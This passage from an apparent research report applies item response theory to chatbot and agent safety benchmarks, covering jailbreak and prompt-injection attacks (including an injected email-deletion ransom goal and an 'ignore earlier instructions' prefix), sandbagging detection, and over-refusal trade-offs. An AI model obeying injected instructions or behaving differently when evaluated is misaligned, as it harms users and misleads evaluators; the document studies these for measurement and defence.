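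One possible reason is the scoring, because the factors in the table match the type of judge exactly. Language models scored all four benchmarks under refusal strictness, text matching scored both under contextual harm, and other kinds of trained model scored both under truthfulness. Each benchmark kept its own judge, so the study can't separate the effect of the judge from that of the content. The conflict between HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard is hard to explain this way, because language models judged both. But AdvBench and HarmBench could have separated partly because text matching scored AdvBench and a language model scored HarmBench. The same problem could arise with agents, where one benchmark checks the final state of an inbox and another checks for a tool call.

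Averaging benchmarks that reward opposite behaviors gives a score that is hard to interpret and hard to estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, then tried to reproduce the resulting ranking from 25 well-chosen items. Their estimate had a correlation of 0.79 with the full ranking. The correlation rose to 0.96 when they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores so that all three benchmarks measured strictness.

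### Eight fits, eight scales

The study fits each of the eight benchmarks separately and does not put them on a common scale. Each fit assumes that abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a θ of 0 means roughly "average for these models" on every benchmark. The factor analysis still works because correlations don't depend on the zero or the unit of either scale.

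The benchmarks were run on mostly the same models, but a mean/sigma link through those models would barely change the scores, because the scales already have nearly the same mean and spread. The link would place a model 1.5 standard deviations above average on HarmBench at about 1.5 above average on OR-Bench-Hard, but given the correlation between the two benchmarks, that model would be expected to score about 1 standard deviation below average.

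HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are much better suited to a concordance than AdvBench and Health-ORSC. Their correlation is above 0.866, the minimum Dorans proposed for a concordance, and predicting θ on one benchmark from θ on the other reduces the typical error by 54% compared with guessing the average. For AdvBench and Health-ORSC, whose correlation is 0.58, the reduction is only 19%.

The models with several abilities did calibrate all the items together. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues allowed only one ability, θ, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench items had strongly positive links to it on average, and OR-Bench-Hard items had negative ones. The single θ therefore mostly measured strictness, and chatbots with a high θ did worse on OR-Bench-Hard.

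### Shorter versions of the same test

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate two-parameter model to each benchmark to reproduce its ranking of chatbots from fewer items. They calibrated the items on most of the chatbots, tested ten others adaptively by always choosing the most informative next item, and checked the resulting rankings. They repeated this over 70 to 100 random splits.

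| Benchmark | Models | Items | Adaptive items needed for a rank correlation of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | More than 3,000 |

None of the six involves agents. They consist of single prompts or multiple-choice questions, and Spagliardi and colleagues leave agents to future work.

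The savings are large, but IRT does not account for all of them. Randomly chosen items did as well as adaptively chosen ones on HarmBench. On SafetyBench, about 556 random items reached the target that adaptive testing had not reached after 3,000. SafetyBench had more than 11,000 items and only 29 models, so its item estimates were probably poor. In the larger study, ten adaptive items predicted the full scores on three benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. With 50 items, however, random selection was as good or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

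Spagliardi and colleagues also report that IRT separates models whose ordinary scores are close to 100%. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models scored above 95%, yet their θ values ran from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of this spread comes from the logit scale, on which scores of 95.7% and 99.9% are 3.8 logits apart even without an IRT model. A score of 99.9% on 1,000 items means a single failure, which is compatible with a true failure rate from almost zero to about 0.6%. A well-defended agent with one failure in 1,000 attacks would have an equally uncertain θ.

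Most important for linking, they warn that item difficulty and discrimination are specific to the models in the calibration, and they advise against treating them as fixed properties of the items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues similarly write that new settings and future models will need their own calibration. If the IRT model holds exactly, an item's difficulty should be the same for any group of models once the scales are aligned. HarmBench appears in both studies with different sets of models, so comparing its item difficulties between them would be an easy way to test this, provided the same judge scored both sets of responses.

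### Adding new items to an existing scale

Attack benchmarks need new items more often than school tests do. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proposes Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which adds items without recalibrating the old ones. The method uses four separate Rasch scales, for refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones, following instructions with constraints, and resisting pressure to agree with a user's false claims. The paper leaves combining the four scales to future work.

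To build a scale, Wang and colleagues generate 500 items by combining plain requests with up to three "skills" that make them harder. For harmful requests, the skills come from a list of 397 jailbreak techniques, such as setting up a role-play. A fixed panel of nine open-weight models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, then attempts each item up to 40 times per model, which gives each model a pass rate on each item instead of a single pass or fail.

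An item becomes an anchor if at least one panel model passes it between 20% and 80% of the time. This rule is better than keeping items with a moderate average pass rate. If eight models always pass an item and the ninth always fails it, the item's difficulty can't be estimated precisely, even though the 89% average looks acceptable. The rule kept 293 anchors for harmful requests and 299 for harmless ones. A Rasch fit then gives each anchor a difficulty on a scale where zero is the panel's average ability.

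A new model answers some of the anchors, and the analyst estimates its θ while holding the anchors' difficulties fixed. If its θ falls outside the panel's range, the anchors are too easy or too hard to measure it well, so a search program combines requests and skills until it has about 50 items that the new model passes roughly half the time. The nine panel models attempt these items too, which makes the panel a common-system link between the old items and the new ones. The analyst holds the panel's abilities fixed, estimates the new items' difficulties from the panel's results, and then uses both old and new items to re-estimate the new model's θ.

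Wang and colleagues checked the scales by removing one panel model at a time and recalibrating. The order of the anchors barely changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.978, and the removed model's θ moved by at most 0.08 logits. Anchor difficulties typically moved by about 0.1 logits, which was 2.5 to 3.6 times as much as in simulated data that followed the Rasch model exactly. A few anchors moved by more than 10 logits, possibly because the removed model had provided their only intermediate result.

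Results are less certain outside the panel's range. For refusing harmful requests, the panel's θ values ranged from −0.76 to 1.05. Falcon-H1R-7B, one of five new models, had a θ of 4.91 after the adaptive test, 3.60 with all the anchors, and 3.28 with all the anchors plus the new items. On an item with a difficulty of 3, these values predict pass rates of 87%, 65% and 57%. The stated standard error of the last estimate was only 0.03, because it treats the item difficulties as known.

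The search also found weaknesses specific to individual models. As a test, Wang and colleagues searched for items that each panel model would pass half the time, then used the fitted scale to predict the model's pass rate on those items. For refusing harmful requests, the predictions averaged near 50% for most models, but 83% for a small DeepSeek model and 71% for Mistral-Nemo. The searches had apparently found prompts that worked unusually well against these two models, so a general θ overstated their safety on those prompts. An automated search for attacks on an agent could easily find similarly model-specific attacks, which would be poor anchors.

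The separate scales also support the finding that stricter models tend to answer fewer harmless requests. Of the five new models, Falcon-H1R-7B had the highest θ for refusing harmful requests and the lowest for answering harmless ones, at −2.20. In the panel, a Qwen model was likewise first on one scale and last on the other.

### Testing items for differences between languages

Dhar and colleagues found that translation changed the difficulty of ordinary questions, and it may do the same to safety prompts. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with MultiJail, a set of 315 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. The study ran 16 models, most at several sampling settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language, giving about 1.9 million responses.

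Their IRT model divides ability and difficulty into parts:

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a[(θ + δ) − (b + γ + τ)]))

Here θ is the configuration's ability in English, and δ is how much its ability changes in another language. The prompt's difficulty in English is b, and γ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole. The remaining term, τ, is the extra difficulty specific to this prompt in this language. A prompt with a large τ shows differential item functioning (DIF).

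Suppose every prompt is one logit harder in Thai. Without anchors, γ = 1 would fit the data as well as τ = 1 for every prompt. Zhang, Patel and colleagues therefore chose 40 anchor prompts whose difficulty and discrimination seemed to vary least between languages, and used a prior to hold their τ close to zero. Few prompts behaved the same way in all ten languages. The usual procedure, which removes prompts with DIF round by round, had left no anchors once the researchers excluded prompts that nearly all models handled safely or nearly all handled unsafely.

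They tested their own selection method on simulated data in which they knew which prompts had DIF. It worked well when DIF made some prompts harder and others easier. Even with DIF in half the prompts, only 4% of the chosen anchors were bad. But when DIF made every affected prompt harder, 34% of the anchors were bad with DIF in 40% of the prompts, and 60% were bad with DIF in half of them, which is worse than random selection would have done. Training against published attacks could well cause such one-sided changes.

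The largest real DIF came from a question about hot-wiring a car, with τ above 8 in Swahili and Bengali. A native speaker found that the Bengali version is about how to warm up a car. Zhang, Patel and colleagues found six severe mistranslations among the prompts with the most extreme τ values, although translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Estimates from two halves of the data had a correlation of 0.90, so most of the DIF was not random noise. An attack copied into a new benchmark can fail like a mistranslated prompt if, for example, it refers to a tool that the benchmark doesn't have.

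The effect of language on safety also varied by model. English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok. Grok gave harmful answers 22% of the time in English and 12% in Bengali, while several GPT models were least safe in Swahili or Javanese. A single conversion from English to Bengali scores would therefore treat Grok and GPT unfairly. Dorans and Holland's test is designed to detect this failure of population invariance.

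Ranking the configurations by θ instead of by plain failure rate moved 43% of them by ten places or more, even though they all had the same prompts. The rankings differed mostly because English was the reference language, so θ describes ability in English, while the failure rate covers all ten languages. When the comparison used θ + δ within each language, the rankings agreed closely. An agent scale with one scaffold as its reference would depend on the choice of scaffold in the same way.

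One factor dominated MultiJail, unlike in the eight-benchmark study. Its eigenvalue (a measure of a factor's strength) was 7.4 times that of the second factor, compared with only 3.3 times in a different multilingual dataset. The MultiJail result is compatible with the eight-benchmark study because every MultiJail item is a harmful request, and the same judge scores every response using the same rule for a safe answer. A single θ can work well within one benchmark even when it fails across several.

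The fitted model predicted held-out responses well when it had been fitted to other responses from the same chatbots. But for a developer's chatbots that were not in the fitting data, the average safety rate of each prompt in each language was a slightly better predictor. This is a warning for agent evaluators, who will often want to predict how a new developer's system will behave.

### Systems that do not fit the scale

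*Person-fit* statistics identify unusual test-takers, whereas DIF tests identify unusual items. Suppose a model of a given ability has chances of 95%, 80%, 20% and 5% of passing four items. It would score two out of four by passing only the two easy items or only the two hard ones, but the first pattern has a probability of 58% and the second 0.01%.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a statistic called l_z, which compares the log-likelihood of the observed responses with the value expected at the model's estimated ability:

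l = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)]
l_z = (l − expected l) / (standard deviation of l)

Here x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A strongly negative l_z means the responses are improbable for a model of that ability.

One experiment tested whether l_z detects *sandbagging*, where a model behaves differently because it is being evaluated. System prompts told models that they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible, either on all HarmBench items or only on some. With its threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models, l_z caught 90% of the runs that were cautious only in the model's weakest category and 97% of those that were cautious only after a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% of the runs that were cautious throughout, because these looked like runs of a generally stricter model. Comparing θ with the model's earlier value caught 84% of these fully cautious runs.

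An agent evaluator could use l_z to look for systems that resist famous attacks but fall for easier, unfamiliar ones. The method has been tested only on sandbagging induced by prompts, and a model trained to evade detection could be harder to catch. In the same experiment, a prompt for uniform caution raised θ by a median of 1.69 logits, enough to cut a 50% failure rate to 16%. A θ estimated for a bare model would therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves with a defensive system prompt.

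Individual responses can also show that a hosted model has changed between tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one service's results changed on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items over two months, when ordinary variation would have changed about 2%.

### From chatbots to agents

IRT can shorten individual safety benchmarks and expose faulty items in them. But the evidence is against one scale for safety in general, because some safety benchmarks reward opposite behaviour. None of the eight benchmarks in the largest study tests prompt injection against agents that use tools, so the study's factors can't show whether InjecAgent and AgentDojo measure the same kind of resistance to it.

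How strictly a model refuses harmful requests may even be a poor guide to how well it resists prompt injection. Spagliardi and colleagues note that a model may withstand direct harmful requests but still be vulnerable to injection. AgentHarm probably has more in common with HarmBench than with AgentDojo, because its harmful requests come from the user.

A conflict like the one between HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard probably arises with agents too. An agent that abandons its task whenever it sees a suspicious email will have a low ASR but will also fail many legitimate requests. Evaluators should therefore estimate resistance and ordinary usefulness as two abilities and report both. A model with one θ for both attack items and ordinary tasks could end up measuring caution, as the single-ability fit to the chatbot benchmarks did.

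## Item-level data from agent security benchmarks

Fitting an item response model requires each system's result on each attack, but benchmark papers usually report only averages.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *measurement db* is a public collection of these tables. In October 2026 it covered 270 benchmarks and 92.1 million responses. Four of its tables are directly relevant to agent security. The collection does not include AgentHarm, but Princeton's HAL team publishes downloadable traces (logs of complete runs) for six agents on its *AgentHarm Benchmark* leaderboard.

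| Data | Systems | Items | What the data record |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 29 | 1,081 | Task completion and attacker success |
| DTap-Bench | 10 | 13,392 | Task completion and attacker success, with run histories |
| LLMail-Inject | 23 | 207,291 | Attacker success |
| OS-Harm | 7 | 512 | Safety and task completion, judged separately |
| AgentHarm (HAL) | 6 | 176 harmful tasks | Harm scores and refusals, with traces |

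The catalogue has no table for InjecAgent, Agent Security Bench or WASP.

The tables have very few systems in common. The AgentDojo and AgentHarm data share only two exact model versions, GPT-4o-mini and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both also include GPT-4o, but in different releases (May and November 2024). A straight line fits any two points exactly, so the fit of a link based on two models can't be tested. AgentDojo could share at most seven models with OS-Harm and ten with DTap-Bench, well short of the 23 to 31 systems that Costa's calculation required. Even then, only the models would be the same, not the whole systems, because OS-Harm's agents operate a computer while AgentDojo's call functions.

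Cost does little to justify the lack of overlap. According to *AgentHarm Benchmark*, running all six agents once cost about $24 in total on the harmful tasks and another $89 on the harmless versions.

LLMail-Inject has the most items but may be the hardest to link. In this public contest, people wrote emails to trick defended email assistants. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of its textbook, lists the contest as a table of 839 contestants by 40 levels, which would measure the attackers' skill. The catalogue lists it as 23 agents by 207,291 emails, which would measure the agents' resistance. But contestants kept rewriting their emails for the agent they were attacking, so they probably tried most emails on only one agent, and a single result can't show whether the email was strong or the agent was weak.

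### How AgentDojo's items divide

AgentDojo is the best worked case because its table has the most systems and a regular structure. Stanford AIMS Lab splits the 1,081 items into 132 ordinary ones and 949 labelled "attack success". The 949 are all the pairings of a user task with an attacker goal from the same application area:

| Application area | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
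| Office work | 40 | 14 | 560 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 35 | 949 |

The other 132 items match the 97 user tasks without an attack plus the 35 attacker goals given to the agent openly.

The first version had 629 pairings because the office area had only six attacker goals. Eight new goals, each paired with 40 user tasks, account for the other 320. The new goals probably come from *AgentDojo-Inspect*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's modified copy of the benchmark, which added office attacks involving bulk data theft. AgentDojo later adopted these attacks. The modified copy also fixed bugs, dropped some poor tasks and added a terminal environment.

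The item text in the table gives the user task and the attacker goal, but not the wording of the injected instruction. AgentDojo lets evaluators choose that wording. If one team used a plain instruction and another a carefully built one, their systems faced different attacks under the same item name.

### What a score of 1 means

Stanford AIMS Lab describes the AgentDojo table as covering "task utility and attacker-goal success" and labels a score of 1 "correct". The documentation doesn't define "correct". On an attacked item, it could mean that the agent did the user's task, that it withstood the attack, or that the attack succeeded. The scores show that it can't mean only that the agent withstood the attack.

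In the table for the benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, a score of 1 probably means that the attack succeeded. GPT-4o averages 0.445 without a defence, 0.352 with a filter that limits its tools and 0.17 with an injection detector. If 1 meant that the agent withstood the attack, both defences would have made GPT-4o easier to attack, and the detector much easier. One attack, which asks the agent to forward every unread email, delete them all and leave a ransom note, has a pass rate of 0%. Under that reading, every system tested would have carried out all three steps.

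Another attack has a pass rate of 2%. If each of the 29 systems contributed a single 0 or 1, the lowest possible rate above zero would be 3.4%, so at least some cells must combine several results. Most likely, the table pools task completion and attacker success and counts each as a 1. An agent that does the user's task and resists the attack would then average 0.5, and so would an agent that fails the user's task and does what the attacker wants. The near-tie between GPT-4o (0.445) and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.455) fits this explanation, because Invariant Labs, a company that hosts AgentDojo traces, had reported that GPT-4o performed best overall and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most resilient to injection.

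An analyst should therefore not fit a resistance scale to the displayed scores. The collection's software loads the separate responses and traces behind each table, as described in torch_measure's *Quick Start*. AgentDojo's own security check is true when the attacker has achieved their goal, so a "withstood" score is 1 minus that result.

Other tables state whether a high score means the attack succeeded or failed, but they don't all use the same direction. Stanford AIMS Lab's *h4rm3l*, a table of jailbreaks against six chat models that was online in June 2026, scores a successful attack as 1 and labels it "correct". Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* covers 81 chat models and gives a high score for refusing. The catalogue also has a second HarmBench table, with 33 systems, that records attack success, so a table's scoring direction can't be inferred from the benchmark's name.

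Scoring successful attacks as 1 reverses the Rasch scale:

P(attack succeeds) = 1 − P(withstands) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b − θ)))

A fit to data that score attack success instead of resistance returns −θ and −b instead of θ and b. An analyst who notices this in a single table can correct it by changing the signs. But pooling data scored in opposite directions can make the scale unusable. Suppose half the items score resistance, half score attack success, and the two halves are equally difficult. A system that withstands 90% of attacks scores 90% on the first half and 10% on the second, while one that withstands 60% scores 60% and 40%. Both average 50%, so the Rasch model rates them as equal.

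In a two-parameter model, the error could show up as negative discrimination for the reversed items, but torch_measure's *Models* constrains discrimination to be positive, so those items would only look uninformative. A simple precaution is to correlate each item's results with the total over the other items before fitting, and to look for whole tables where the correlation flips sign.

h4rm3l combines 113 attack programs with 50 harmful requests, but the displayed table has only 48 columns, one per request. Its cells therefore don't show which attack worked. This also makes linking harder, because the attack is the part that another benchmark could reuse.

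### Shared goals and shared tasks

AgentDojo's pairings violate local independence because they reuse both attacker goals and user tasks. Each attacker goal appears in 40 office items, and each office task appears in 14 attacked items. If an agent solves a task without opening the file that contains the injection, all 14 attacks on that task fail together.

A model can include both effects as deviations specific to each system:

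logit P(withstands) = θ_s − b_i + u_s,goal + v_s,task

Here u is how much better system s does on one attacker goal than its θ predicts, and v is the same for one user task. If the deviations have standard deviations σ_u and σ_v, the squared standard error of θ is roughly

SE² ≈ 1/I + σ_u²/G + σ_v²/T

where I is the ordinary test information. G and T are the effective numbers of goals and tasks, which are lower than 35 and 97 because office work supplies more than half the pairings. They come to about 30 and 85.

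If a system withstands about 90% of the 949 attacks, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of 0.11 logits. With σ_u = 1 and σ_v = 0.5, the error doubles to 0.22 logits, and the 949 attacks provide as much information as about 230 independent ones. Lowering σ_u to 0.5 raises that number to about 480. These standard deviations are assumptions and would have to be estimated from the real data.

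Writing more user tasks would barely reduce the error. With σ_u = 1 and 35 equally common goals, the error would be at least 0.17 logits even with thousands of tasks for every goal. Adding eight new goals would reduce it much more than adding 320 new pairings of user tasks with old goals, although AgentDojo's eight new goals may overlap if they all concern data theft.

An analyst can check for the dependence before choosing a remedy. After fitting a Rasch model, the analyst subtracts the predicted probability from each result and correlates the residuals between pairs of items. About 14,000 pairs of attacked items share a goal. Each correlation is very noisy because it is based on only 29 systems, but a clearly higher average for these pairs than for pairs that share nothing shows that sharing a goal makes items dependent.

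The standard remedy is a *testlet* model. A testlet is a group of items that share material, such as questions about one reading passage, and the model gives each system an extra deviation for each group. torch_measure includes a Rasch version and a helper that builds the groups from item names. However, it assigns each item to only one testlet, and an AgentDojo pairing belongs to both a goal and a task. If only one grouping is possible, goal is the better choice because there are fewer goals and their effects are probably larger. Modeling both requires crossed random effects, as in the equation above.

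A *many-facet* model does a different job. It splits the difficulty of an attack into parts, for example

b = b_task + b_goal + b_wording

so that about 130 task and goal parameters can replace 949 separate difficulties. This is a great help with only 29 systems. It would also let evaluators compare attack wordings, provided the data recorded them. But facets describe what makes an attack hard for every system. They don't capture one system's unusual strength against one goal, so a many-facet model without the deviations u and v would still report errors that are too small. The many-facet Rasch model in torch_measure allows one extra facet, so task, goal and wording together would need custom code.

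### Empty cells

Evaluators filled only 74% of the AgentDojo table. The eight newer goals account for 328 items, which are 320 pairings and the eight goals given openly. If four systems ran every item and the other 25 ran only the remaining 753, the table would be 73.8% full. The four are probably Llama 3.3 70B and its fine-tuned version, Meta-SecAlign-70B, each with and without a repeated user prompt, because they supply the only sample answers shown for two of the newer attacks. Other patterns could also produce 74%, but under this one, the difficulty estimates for nearly a third of the items would come from four versions of one base model.

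IRT worked well despite missing results in Kang's simulation, but its estimates can be wrong when only newer, stronger systems have been tested on the newer attacks. Suppose developers have trained the new systems against the old attacks, so that their resistance (θ) is 2 on those attacks but only 1 in general. They withstand half of the new attacks, so the true difficulty of those attacks is 1. But the fitted model estimates the systems' θ as 2 from the old attacks, and so also estimates the new attacks' difficulty as 2. For an older system at θ = 1 that was never tested on the new attacks, it predicts a 27% chance of withstanding them, when the true chance is 50%. The existing results don't reveal this error, but running a few older systems on the new attacks would.

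Stanford AIMS Lab lists other reasons for gaps in AI evaluations: cost, closed models that can't run locally, and evaluators skipping benchmarks on which they expect a model to do badly. The last is the most damaging, because whether a score is missing then depends on what it would have been. If a developer estimates a system's θ on two benchmarks with an error of 0.3 logits each and publishes only the higher estimate, the published value is about 0.17 logits too high on average. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues avoided such gaps in their chatbot study by running the evaluations themselves.

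### Twenty-nine systems, 22 models

The 29 systems in the AgentDojo table use only 22 models, from five developers. GPT-4o accounts for five rows, one without a defence and four with different defences. Three other models each appear twice. The newest commercial model is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, so the calibration provides little information about current agents.

Rows that share a model also share its weaknesses. If deviations from the Rasch prediction have a correlation of 0.5 between versions of the same model, the 29 rows give an estimate of an attack's difficulty about as precise as 20 independent systems would. Similarities between models from one developer would reduce the equivalent number of independent systems further.

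Dropping the variants would waste data. A better approach is to write a system's resistance as the sum of a model part and a defence part, and let related rows share the model part:

θ_system = θ_model + δ_defence

The AgentDojo table supports this only weakly. The defence of repeating the user's prompt was tested on four models. The other three defences were tested only on GPT-4o, so their general effect can't be separated from how well they suit that model.

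### Should evaluators publish every result?

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that every published evaluation should include the items, test conditions, responses and scores. The project behind the paper built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models, to show that this is practical. OpenEval's format stores the original item separately from the exact input given to the model. For an injection benchmark, this would preserve the attack wording that is now missing.

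The best argument for releasing item-level data is that it can reveal faults that averages hide. One test in the archive contains 1,000 short puzzles meant to measure simple deduction, and the answer is always an animal. When the researchers grouped the puzzles by which models solved them, the puzzles tended to group by answer. One group consisted entirely of puzzles whose answer was "sheep", and another almost entirely of puzzles whose answer was "wolf". Models apparently differed in which animals they tended to name, as well as in how well they reasoned. The same analysis could show whether AgentDojo's attacks group by attacker goal, which can't be determined from published ASRs.

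One objection to releasing item-level data is the extra work. Evaluators already have the responses, so they don't need to rerun anything, but someone has to convert, check and store them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* acknowledges that maintaining a shared archive takes sustained effort, and proposes common formats and converters to reduce it.

Contamination is a stronger objection. Once attacks are public, developers can train on them, deliberately or not, and a model may learn to resist the published wording without becoming more resistant in general. The position paper argues that public records help developers filter test items out of training data and help outsiders check whether they did. It also accepts secret test sets, verified access and delayed release. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OS-Harm* includes a weaker safeguard, a request from the benchmark's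 creators that nobody train directly on the examples.

The position paper does not discuss misuse, which is a greater concern for attacks than for exam questions. A table of attack texts and the systems each one defeated would give an attacker a list of what to try. Withholding the item text may not be enough. Stanford AIMS Lab left out the text of the h4rm3l requests because the original dataset restricts access, but the sample responses on the same page include complete attack prompts.

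Fitting an IRT model doesn't require the text of the attacks, so evaluators could publish the results with stable codes for the user task, attacker goal, wording, model, scaffold and defence, and share the attacks and traces only with vetted researchers. Anyone could then fit IRT models, test for shared goals and link benchmarks through common systems. Researchers would still need to see the attack to work out why an anchor behaves oddly, as they did with the mistranslated MultiJail prompts.

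## Running the same models on several agent benchmarks

The public item-level tables share too few systems to link one agent benchmark to another. Evaluators can get the missing data by running the same models on several benchmarks. They can first compare how the models rank on each benchmark, because a linking formula with a positive unit m doesn't change the ranking. If two benchmarks reliably rank the same systems in different orders, they can't share a scale.

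### Twelve models on four benchmarks

Li and colleagues, who catalogued 40 agent safety benchmarks, also compared twelve models on four of them:

- On AgentHarm, each model received 50 harmful tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the judge for every model, including itself.
- On AgentDojo, each model faced 50 attacks from each of five application areas, and its score is the average over the areas. One area is an enlarged copy of the office area, and only five models completed it.
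- On InjecAgent, each model faced 50 cases with the prefix that tells the agent to ignore its earlier instructions. Without the prefix, most models had an attack success rate (ASR) near zero.
- ODCV-Bench has no attacker. It puts an agent under pressure to reach a performance target by breaking an ethical or legal constraint, in 40 scenarios with two versions each. Li and colleagues took these scores from the benchmark's own release, in which a panel of AI judges rated the severity of each violation.

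All the scores below are percentages, and higher means less safe.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 24 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4 | 50 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 100 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 100 | 0 | 45 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6 | 55 | 0 | 33 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 50 | 0 | 39 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 12 | 89 | 0 | 35 |
| GLM-5.1 | 12 | 97 | 0 | 25 |
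| Qwen 3.5 35B | 16 | 76 | 0 | 36 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20 | 97 | 0 | 30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 40 | 2 | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 92 | 42 | 16 |

Llama 4 Maverick has no AgentHarm score because rate limits kept interrupting the run.

Li and colleagues measured agreement with two statistics. *Kendall's τ* (tau) compares two rankings by going through every pair of models. A pair is concordant if both benchmarks put the same model ahead, and discordant if they put different models ahead:

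τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Four models make six pairs, so two rankings that disagree about only one pair have τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. τ ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. All the values below are τ_b, which adjusts the denominator for ties.

*Kendall's W* measures agreement among several rankings at once. The analyst adds up each model's ranks over all the benchmarks. If the benchmarks agree, some models have very low totals and others very high ones. If they don't, the totals are all similar. With B benchmarks, N models, and S as the sum of the squared differences between the totals and their mean,

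W = 12S / (B²(N³ − N))

W is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when every model has the same rank total. With B benchmarks, random rankings give a W of 1/B on average, which is 0.25 for four benchmarks.

For the eleven models with complete results, Li and colleagues report W = 0.10 with p = 0.94, meaning that random rankings would agree at least this well 94% of the time. They conclude that the choice of benchmark can reverse a safety ranking. For example, Grok 4.20 looks the least safe on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. The strongest pairwise correlation, between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, was −0.53, but it was not significant after correction for six comparisons.

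This looks like bad news for a common scale, but the result is weaker than it seems.

### Ten models with no failures on InjecAgent

Ten of the twelve models withstood all 50 InjecAgent attacks. Their scores are all at the bottom of the range, so they don't distinguish these models (a *floor effect*). A model with no failures in 50 cases could still have a true ASR of up to about 7%. If two models had true ASRs of 3% and 1%, the 3% model would do worse only about 62% of the time with 50 cases each. Otherwise, they would tie or come out in the wrong order.

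The ties also limit W. Without a correction for them, W could not have exceeded 0.67 even if the other three benchmarks had ranked all eleven models identically, with Grok as the least safe. The highest correlation between any two benchmarks, 0.45 between AgentHarm and InjecAgent, depends entirely on one failure by Grok.

InjecAgent's attack wording may explain the floor. Debenedetti and colleagues tried the same wording in AgentDojo, where it succeeded against GPT-4o 5.7% of the time. Their own wording, written as if the message came from the user, succeeded 57.7% of the time.

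The four benchmarks also test different things. AgentHarm tests whether an agent refuses a harmful user, and ODCV-Bench tests whether it keeps to the rules under pressure. Explaining chatbot safety data took at least two factors, so some disagreement between kinds of risk is expected. Only the comparison between AgentDojo and InjecAgent shows whether two injection benchmarks agree, but InjecAgent gives the same score to 10 of the 12 models, all except Grok and Llama.

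### The direction of the AgentDojo scores

Li and colleagues calculate the AgentDojo score as 1 − security. This is correct if "security" is the share of attacks the agent withstood. If it is the share of attacks that succeeded, the scores are reversed and the safest models look the most vulnerable.

AgentDojo's own security check is true when the attack succeeds. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which tests a defence on AgentDojo, describes the check the same way. Invariant Labs, which helped develop the benchmark, defines security as whether an attacker can achieve their goal.

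However, Li and colleagues ran AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al.) in Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Inspect's documentation for its version of the benchmark is ambiguous because it defines security as whether the agent avoided the malicious goal, then adds "targeted attack success rate" in brackets, which measures the opposite.

The scores suggest that the column gives the share of attacks that failed rather than the share that succeeded. As printed, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out the attacker's goal in every case, although some AgentDojo goals take as many as twenty steps. GPT-4o, the easiest model to attack in the original paper, did so in 48% of cases. In Inspect's own test of its version, the much older Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an ASR of 8.5%.

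Results for newer models also suggest that the ASR column in Li and colleagues' table is reversed. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) ran AgentDojo with fixed attacker goals on GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and found ASRs between 0% and 1.5%. Earlier models from the same developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.5) have ASRs of 97% to 100% in Li and colleagues' table as printed, or 0% to 3% if the column is reversed. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B are close to 50% either way, so they don't help to show whether it is reversed. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks for AgentDojo, found that the benchmark's standard attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against an undefended DeepSeek-v4-Pro.

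Li and colleagues offer another explanation, that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including injected ones. They point out that the models rank in much the same order across AgentDojo's four main application areas, with τ between 0.76 and 0.92. But reversing the scores in every area would leave these correlations unchanged, so they can't show whether the scores are reversed.

A reversal is therefore very likely, but the documentation doesn't settle it. The table shows both readings, recalculated from the published scores.

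| Statistic | Published | Recalculated as printed | Recalculated with AgentDojo reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, four benchmarks | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| W, corrected for ties | – | 0.19 | 0.56 |
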